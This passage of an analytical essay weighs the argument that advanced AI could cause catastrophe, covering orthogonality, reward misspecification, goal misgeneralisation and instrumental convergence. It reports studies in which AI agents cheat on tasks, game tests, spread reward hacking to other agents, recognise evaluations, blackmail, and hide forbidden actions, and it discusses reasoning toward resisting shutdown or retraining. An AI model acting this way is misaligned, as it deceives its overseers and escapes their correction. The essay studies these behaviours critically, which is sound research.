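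The philosopher Adam Bales also thinks the argument fails. Harris's *Summary* of Bales's paper separates three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what a maximiser will do. There are reasons to doubt all three. Training tends to remove weaknesses that hurt a system's performance in practice, so a weakness that nobody exploits could survive. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of a terrible outcome, however tiny, violates continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory, without suffering a certain loss. And knowing that a system maximises something does little to help us predict its behaviour unless we also know what it maximises.

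These objections defeat the claim that intelligence guarantees maximisation, but they don't show that advanced AI would be safe. The agent Thornley describes can't rank an egg against an album, yet it plans ahead, foresees every trade and never wastes money. Such an agent could still pursue a dangerous goal very effectively.

### People build agents because agents are useful

Tarsney thinks it far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. He still expects people to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. This defence of the premise is much simpler than one that relies on a theorem.

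MIRI argues that solving long problems amounts to pursuing a goal. It notes that people who found ChatGPT not very goal-oriented also tended to find it bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. MIRI thinks the two weaknesses are connected because events keep disrupting plans, so a system can finish a long project only if it foresees obstacles, gets around them and keeps working. As an early sign of this, MIRI points to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did more long-term planning than its predecessors and pursued tasks more tenaciously. The long research tasks that OpenAI's agents now complete are further evidence for MIRI's view.

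Commercial demand is a strong reason to expect AI systems with goals, because customers pay for finished work. It is also a fairly good reason to expect open-ended goals in jobs such as defending a network or running a business. But a company that uses an agent to speed up its payments page wants the agent to stop when the page is fast, stay within its budget and leave everything else alone, and hardly anyone has a commercial reason to want a system that sacrifices everything to one goal. Such a system would more likely come about by accident, for example because training rewarded persistence more than restraint.

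### Drexler's alternative: many narrow services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be an agent. It could be a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. To develop a drug, one service might suggest molecules, another might predict which of them are poisonous, and another might plan how to manufacture the best one, with people making the decisions in between. AI research could work the same way, so the services could improve quickly without any single system improving itself or having a plan for the world.

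Each service would have a natural stopping point, and people could compare the results of rival services before acting on them. The proposal's weakness is that the people between the services are slow and expensive. Competition could push companies to replace them with an agent, turning a collection of services into something much more like an agent. Carlsmith's doubt about the incentives premise shows that he takes such an arrangement seriously but doesn't expect it to prevail.

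The AI industry in 2026 partly fits Drexler's forecast. A single general model now does work that he would have divided among many services, which counts against the forecast. But people still assign OpenAI's research agents their tasks, and those tasks end. The arrangement will look less like Drexler's if people also let agents choose their next task.

### How consistently models pursue goals

A system that pursues its goals erratically may be poorly suited to taking over the world. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models, when they fail, tend to repeat the same mistake or do something different on each attempt.

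They gave models each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the proportion of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose two coding agents each pass half of a program's tests on average. One passes the same half on every attempt, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test on 15 of 30 attempts, so its bias² and variance are both 0.25 and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

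The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge and questions about topics such as self-preservation, and worked on 500 software problems. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers picked because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt.

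In every setting, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially less consistent. Averaging many answers to a question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent can't average over attempts after it has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

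The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed about the same or fell, and the results were noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained models with at most 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it. The paper also includes an older survey of 15 people, in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second.

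Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a bad goal because their training rewarded it.

A critic writing as RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. It is the proportion of the error that is random, however small the error is. An agent that passes a test on 27 of 30 attempts has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an agent that passes on 15. An agent's error-incoherence equals its pass rate on any single pass-or-fail test that it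 sometimes fails, so it could become more reliable and more "incoherent" at the same time. This link to pass rate doesn't explain the finding about longer attempts, because accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but it makes comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret.

RobertM also points out that in most of the experiments on size, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. The researchers replied under his post that two of their three kinds of evidence, the toy experiment and the survey, showed inconsistency rising with intelligence. Those two are the least informative about real AI systems. The researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and they revised both the paper and a blog post about it. Their current claim, that smarter models are not consistently more coherent, is easier to defend.

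Even the finding about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. This explanation is plausible for multiple-choice tests, but less clearly so for software.

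*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may fail because it loses track of an instruction it read much earlier, doesn't look for a danger it could easily find, or has the wrong values. The essay predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency. It proposes testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent acts and checking whether the error disappears, but reports no results. If the prediction is right, inconsistency offers only temporary protection, because developers have good reason to give agents better memories.

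For the catastrophe argument, the study's main limitation is that it compares separate attempts. If 30 copies of an agent each pursued a different wrong goal with complete determination, their results would vary widely and the measure would count them as incoherent, but any one of them might be dangerous. The researchers accept that they did not study whether errors are consistent within a single attempt. They would still prefer the copies to disagree, which is reasonable, since agents with conflicting goals would find it harder to work together. A more direct test of the premise would be to follow one current agent through several days of work and record whether its mistakes keep leading towards the same outcome.

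## Why a capable system's goals might be wrong

An agent that works towards an outcome for days is a worry only if the outcome is bad. The catastrophe argument therefore needs a reason to expect that some capable systems will have goals nobody wanted. People often cite the orthogonality thesis here, but the thesis is only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The reasons to expect bad goals come from how developers train AI systems.

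### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that an agent could exist at more or less any point on it. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

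Bostrom thinks people misjudge the range of possible goals because they compare only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had very similar minds compared with all the minds that could exist, even though they seem very different to other humans. An AI might share none of the concerns that evolution gave them both, such as food, safety and reputation. Bostrom wrote this in 2012, before developers began training AI systems on huge amounts of human writing. Such systems may well start out closer to human concerns than the systems he had in mind.

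The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that bad goals are likely. A skilled pilot could want to crash an airliner, but that possibility is not evidence of how many pilots do. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. On likelihood, he separately claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models are some evidence against this, since they pick up a lot of human-like behaviour from their training data before anyone gives them a task.

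### Whether intelligence would bring good values

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might not behave well even if it understood ethics better than people do. He draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, a machine could believe that killing is wrong and be no more inclined to avoid it.

Some philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold without it. Even if certain moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a stronger desire might outweigh them, or a very intelligent machine might never form them. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a deeper sense, so an agent could be intelligent without being fully rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would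 choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. That preference may be irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning around it, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

These replies show that an intelligent machine could lack good values, but they leave open whether one that has learned from centuries of human moral argument would lack them.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the role of the orthogonality thesis in the larger argument. They reconstruct that argument from two premises: superintelligence is possible and would be beyond human control, and the orthogonality thesis is true. In their view, the first premise assumes general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing, while the second assumes only skill at finding means to an end. If "intelligence"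 means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon conclude only that this argument fails to show that AI is dangerous, not that AI is safe.

One argument uses the example of a machine whose goal is to win at Go. According to this argument, if the machine is clever enough to realise that it could bribe its opponent, it should also be able to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

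A capable machine could probably consider whether its goals are worth pursuing, but considering a thought doesn't require acting on it. In one version of chess, each player tries to lose all their pieces. The board and most of the rules are the same as in ordinary chess, and a player can't learn which version is worth playing by studying them. Müller and Cannon also seem to overestimate what the premise about control requires. A machine could defeat people through better science, strategy and persuasion, which are all ways of finding means to an end. Their objection does leave some uncertainty, because people who reflect on their goals sometimes change them and a reflective machine might too, though nobody has shown that the change would favour humanity.

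### Rewarding the wrong thing

Developers rarely write a goal directly into a modern AI system. During much of its training, the system acts, and the developers score the results and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward, and reward misspecification happens when it doesn't match what the developers want.

Thorstad describes a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues in which a small program, or agent, had to keep tomatoes watered in a simulated world. The fewer dry tomatoes it could see, the higher its reward. Suppose the plants dry out so quickly that even an agent that waters constantly always sees two dry ones. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, it sees none, so wearing the bucket scores better than watering. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores best, so the agent learned to wear the bucket and stop watering.

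The training worked in this case because it found the best solution to the problem the designers had actually set. A less capable agent might never have discovered the bucket and would have kept watering. Greater ability can therefore make misspecification worse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that makes the same kind of mistake on a far larger scale by giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research.

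### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is exactly right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the system does well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

Thorstad's example comes from an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. An agent played a game in which it used keys to open chests, and it earned points only for opening chests. Suppose every training level has three keys and ten chests. Collecting every key always helps, so an agent that aims to collect keys for their own sake scores about as well as one that aims to open chests. In a new level with ten keys and three chests, an agent that aims to open chests needs only three keys, but one that aims to collect keys goes after all ten. When the real agent reached levels with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored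 the chests. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a final goal rather than an instrumental one.

There was nothing wrong with the reward, so correcting it would not have helped. The designers needed training levels in which the two goals led to different behaviour, but they would have had to anticipate the mistake to provide them.

In present-day language models too, examples of good behaviour don't by themselves settle which values a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models first on documents discussing a written description of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. But this finding also gives developers a new way to influence which values a model learns, and Li and colleagues used it to reduce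 misbehaviour substantially.

### Why a wrong goal may be hard to detect

Anyone watching the key collector could see what had gone wrong. A wrong goal is much harder to detect in a large language model, because researchers can only partly interpret the model's internal workings and mostly have to judge it by its behaviour. Behaviour reveals a wrong goal only in situations where the right goal would have made the system act differently, and nobody has a list of those situations for a system that can do almost any office job.

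The system may also realise that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model scored 0%, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about how AI models work internally. But the model had become far better at recognising tests. A system that wanted power and a harmless one that had learned what testers like to see would both have strong reason to behave well when they recognised a test, so the score is poor evidence either way.

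Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this may become less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. All of this supports Carlsmith's alignment difficulty premise, which concerns dangerous systems that still look attractive to deploy.

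### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

Unlike the tomato and key agents, language models can usually work out what their designers want, and some critics think this removes most of the danger. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker ridiculed the idea of a machine brilliant enough to overpower humanity but foolish enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding a request. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

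The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued more specifically in 2023 that language models understand morality well, so they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Thorstad develops this argument. When he asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the game gave points for chests. Thorstad also expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, much as they do in people.

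The usual reply is that a system can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfill it. A con artist understands very well what the victim wants. A safe model has to know what people mean and act accordingly. GPT-4o's answer shows that it had the knowledge, but it was answering a question about a game rather than playing one, so the answer doesn't show how it would act.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and, in some runs, told them to solve the tasks legitimately, without searching the internet for solutions. A stricter version of the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest instructions, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four models.

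These models very likely understood the instruction, and it removed about three-quarters of the cheating. Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Thorstad are therefore right that understanding helps, but it was not enough to stop the cheating entirely. There is also little sign that greater ability will solve the problem by itself. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model in its own analysis of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

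### How wrong the goals would have to be

Thorstad mainly objects that supporters of the argument show that some misalignment is likely and then assume a catastrophic amount of it. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The argument works only if a system's goals are wrong enough that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve them.

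He describes two ways this could be true. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives much too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, the agent may give that harm a large weight, but it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at that goal outweighs the harm.

Suppose an agent could either continue its task under human control or take power and achieve more, and that an attempt to take power would certainly succeed. The numbers below are invented.

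| Agent | Extra value from taking power | Cost it assigns to disempowering people | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly misaligned | 40 | 1,000 | Stays under control |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 40 | 20 | Takes power |
| Rapid swamping | 5,000 | 1,000 | Takes power |

Capping how much the task can be worth to a system would keep the task from swamping other considerations, but the system could still give them too little weight. The payments agent, which gave no weight to a colleague's unsaved work, is a small example of this underweighting.

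Thorstad argues that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree required, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. That seems right. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which adapts a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

However, whether an agent's goals are wrong enough to cause catastrophe depends partly on what it can do. The first and third agents in the table could be the same agent a few years apart. If its goal is to make money, and more money is always better, the value it places on taking power grows with its abilities, while the penalty it assigns to disempowering people stays at 1,000. At some point it would choose to take power, even though its values had not changed. So if current systems have open-ended goals, their good behaviour is weaker evidence of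 future good behaviour than it looks. An agent that refused to take power no matter how much it stood to gain would not have this problem.

### Whether safe AI needs human-like motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present methods will produce AI systems with alien motives. Training favours whatever earns reward, they say, so a system would end up with a messy set of strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour in training. The same drives would lead to disaster in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar situation.

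In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that the concern about alien motives has real force. They would be a serious problem in a system built to reshape the long-term future as it saw fit, because even small flaws in its values could be disastrous. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely. Such a system mainly needs to reject opportunities to act against people, whatever it would gain by taking them, and its reasons for rejecting them can be strange.

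He compares such systems to programs that classify images. These don't see as people do, and carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but they are often reliable enough to use. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because an image classifier doesn't choose which pictures it sees, while an agent's own actions can take it into situations its developers never tested.

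Carlsmith grants that rules against particular actions have a known weakness. A system that still wants some long-term outcome may look for the nearest route the rules don't block. For instance, if the payments agent may not read customers' passwords, it might ask another program that can read them to do the work. He also grants that alien motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that the first high-stakes attempt has to succeed. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later systems safe. He still considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on alien motives to restrain AI that is smarter than people.

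If Carlsmith is right, supporters of the catastrophe argument have to show both that a system has odd or imperfect motives and that those motives would not stop it from taking power when it had a real opportunity.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, the security startup behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

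| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Training a capable agent therefore does not inevitably make it cheat often, which counts against the most pessimistic versions of the alignment difficulty premise. But the high rates show that companies release systems that often misbehave, as the premise would lead us to expect.

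Low rates of cheating are harder to interpret. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes an exchange about an earlier version of Astra, in which a critic objected that rarely cheating is not the same as being aligned. An OpenAI employee agreed, and expected such measures to "break discontinuously", but maintained that Astra was in some real sense more aligned than its predecessor. Both claims are plausible. An agent that doesn't cheat on small tasks is better than one that does, but nothing in the tests would make a large betrayal worthwhile.

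### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and an agent that behaves well alone may not do so among other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as an agent. He used six commercial models and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed every agent not to get around the tests and to report any task it couldn't complete.

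In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats made cheating less common but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

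The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid merely told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and weren't told this. Seeing a cheat also showed agents how to do it, which may explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards.

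The agents' cheating looks more like a bad habit they picked up than the pursuit of a secret goal. The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where the rate of cheating was 70% among agents whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had started with an empty record. But the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. The study is therefore weak evidence that these models have wrong final goals, but better evidence that wrong behaviour is hard to detect, because a developer who tested one agent at a time would have seen little of it.

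About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Whether good training carries over

Goal misgeneralisation would be much less of a worry if developers could reliably train good behaviour that held up in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to do this. They began with fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They concluded that the main cause was that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which worked well enough for chat but didn't prepare the models to act as agents with tools. This is a good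 reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but this only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

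They then got the same improvement from a dataset about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest one. In it, the AI faced no dilemma of its own. A user asked for advice about a difficult ethical situation, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The quality of the answers mattered, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution better. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

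These results are encouraging because lessons from giving advice carried over to a very different kind of situation. They suggest the alignment difficulty premise may be less likely to hold for systems at roughly the current level. But training directly on dilemmas like those in the test raised test scores without a matching improvement in separate audits, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model much safer than it was. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. They have no systematic evidence about how well the methods will work on more capable models.

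Later reports from Anthropic are less hopeful. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports further failures by leading models in tests of AI agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. In December, Lindsey wrote that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and computer systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey gives no rates, so we can't tell how common such behaviour is. But these incidents had real targets, whereas the dilemmas in the May study were fictional. They are compatible with the successes in May, since training can make misbehaviour much rarer without eliminating it. The important question for the alignment difficulty premise is whether developers can tell which methods have worked before they release a system that could do serious damage.

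## Instrumental convergence: the thesis and what present systems do

An AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on an island would have a goal nobody wanted, but it isn't obvious why it would come into conflict with people. The catastrophe argument uses the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why. Counting sand takes time, energy and equipment, and an AI can't count while it is switched off, so even this AI would have some reason to stay running and gather resources.

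In a 2008 paper, Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to study their own workings, improve themselves, turn vague goals into explicit utility functions, and behave more like the rational agents of economic theory. They would also guard their goals and their measures of success against tampering, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he applied this reasoning to a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took great care, he said, it would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

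Bostrom named and defined the thesis in 2012. An instrumental goal is convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He gives exceptions for most of them. He also warns that we can know an agent's instrumental goals without knowing how it will pursue them, because a superintelligence might find methods that no human has thought of.

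### Survival

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange in which Stuart Russell defended his best-known example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything to it, and there is a 1% chance that a passer-by will switch it off on the way. If the robot ignores the passer-by, its expected utility is 0.99. If it can raise that to 1 by pressing a button that disables the passer-by, it will. Russell argues that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

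The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carried a 2% risk that somebody would destroy the robot before it delivered the coffee, the expected utility of pressing it would be only 0.98, and the robot would leave the passer-by alone. Russell replied that he had defined a problem without this risk, and that changing the problem doesn't make his answer wrong. Both seem right. The robot has a reason to avoid shutdown in either case, but whether it acts on that reason depends on its chances of success. The example is therefore most worrying for a system that is much more capable than the people around it.

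An agent's reason to survive can also disappear. In the same exchange, the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, people can turn it off. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so an agent may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Suppose a company replaced the agent working on its slow payments page with a better one with the same instructions. The page would probably be fixed sooner, so an agent that cared only about the page would have reason to welcome its replacement.

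### Keeping the same goals

An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals in the future if it still has them then. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books could end up destroying them if an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books. Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software agents. Of the instrumental goals, it would also make training mistakes hardest to correct, because an agent with a wrong goal would have a reason to resist retraining.

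Sometimes an agent would do better by changing its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might adopt a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, to deter attackers. Or it might delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. People also change their goals deliberately, as when they decide to have a child and expect to come to value that child for its own sake.

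Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, raise the more radical objection that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she stops painting. On their view, she was never irrational, because on the first day she was painting and on the second she no longer had the goal.

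A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one this way. She has to keep the goal to achieve it, so by giving it up she fails to take a necessary means to something she wants.

The disagreement is partly about how an agent values the future. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ the agent's present way of scoring states, and Vₜ the way it will score them at time *t*. It could judge a plan by either of these totals:

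- by its present goal: Σ V₀(*s*ₜ)
- by whatever goal it has at each moment: Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ)

If Marian judges the future by her present goal, a future without a blue wall scores badly, even if she won't care about the wall by then, so she presses the button. If she judges it by whatever goal she will have at each moment, she needn't mind losing her present one. But another participant in the discussion points out that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals. It would be hard to get useful work out of it, so developers have good reason to build agents that judge the future by their present goals.

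Southan says that the argument doesn't assume either way of scoring. He also grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might protect its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Given these concessions, the catastrophe argument is almost unaffected, because it depends on a prediction that dangerous systems will tend to protect their goals, which could be true even if giving them up would not be irrational. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality does bias them towards preserving those desires.

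### Resources and self-improvement

Space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, and Omohundro adds that an agent has no automatic reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about one small region could use resources from far away, turning distant matter into computers for planning and defences for the region. With spacecraft that build copies of themselves, the expansion might require little more than one successful launch.

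These examples assume that resources are easy to acquire. Bostrom accepts that acquiring them may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the necessary technology or whose competitors have already taken what is available. Renting a thousand more servers, for example, would use up the payments agent's budget without helping it find a faulty database query any sooner. The incentive to acquire resources is strongest for an agent that is already far more powerful than its rivals.

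Self-improvement helps because an agent that gets better at planning will do better at everything afterwards. Omohundro doubts that developers could prevent self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code, because the system would treat the restriction as another obstacle and might build a second program to do the improved thinking. Bostrom expects the incentive to self-improve to be very strong for an agent that has fairly open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because the first superintelligence could shape the future as it liked.

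However, intelligence uses resources, and an agent that can get reliable advice may not need much of its own. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Self-improvement can also conflict with goal preservation. A subtle change to an agent's goals could ruin its whole future by its present standards, so Omohundro expects agents to study themselves closely before they change anything. An agent that couldn't tell how an upgrade would affect its goals would have a good reason to refuse it.

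### How much power an agent would seek

The claim that power is useful for almost any goal doesn't imply that AI systems would disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. A comparison with money shows how much stronger each claim in the table is than the one above it.

| Claim | Applied to AI and power | Applied to people and money |
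|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Power would help agents reach a wide range of goals | Money would help most people reach their goals |
| Goal pursuit | A wide range of agents would probably seek power | Most people try to earn money |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | A wide range of agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would do anything for money, whatever the harm to others |

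Thorstad is glad to earn a salary but wouldn't rob a bank. The stolen money would be just as useful, but he weighs its usefulness against his other values.

A defender who wants to get from goal realisation to goal pursuit therefore has to say what else AI systems will value and how strongly, because even if power would serve one of a system's goals, seeking it might damage others. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would itself be a disaster for many final goals, including any that involve human welfare. To get from goal pursuit to catastrophic goal pursuit, the defender therefore also has to show that catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping is likely.

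The bank example is a good objection to the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. It is less reassuring about AI, because Thorstad's restraint comes from values that most people share, and the alignment difficulty premise is about whether AI systems will reliably have such values. Instrumental convergence therefore explains why bad values would be so dangerous in a capable system, but it is not a separate reason to expect a system to have them.

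The catastrophic goal pursuit thesis may also be stronger than the catastrophe argument needs. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, not that a wide range of agents do. Similarly, banks need vaults even though very few people would rob one. If companies deploy a great many agents, catastrophe could follow even if only a small fraction were willing to seize power, provided that those agents were able to succeed. But a defender who relies on rare cases can no longer argue that almost any AI would seek power, and needs evidence of how rare such agents are and whether other agents or people could stop them.

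### Whether a drive to dominate comes from evolution

Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in our own ancestors. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, but AI systems didn't evolve this way and don't need them. They add that even among animals, the intelligent ones don't always seek dominance. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent, yet they live largely solitary lives and the females do not seek dominance.

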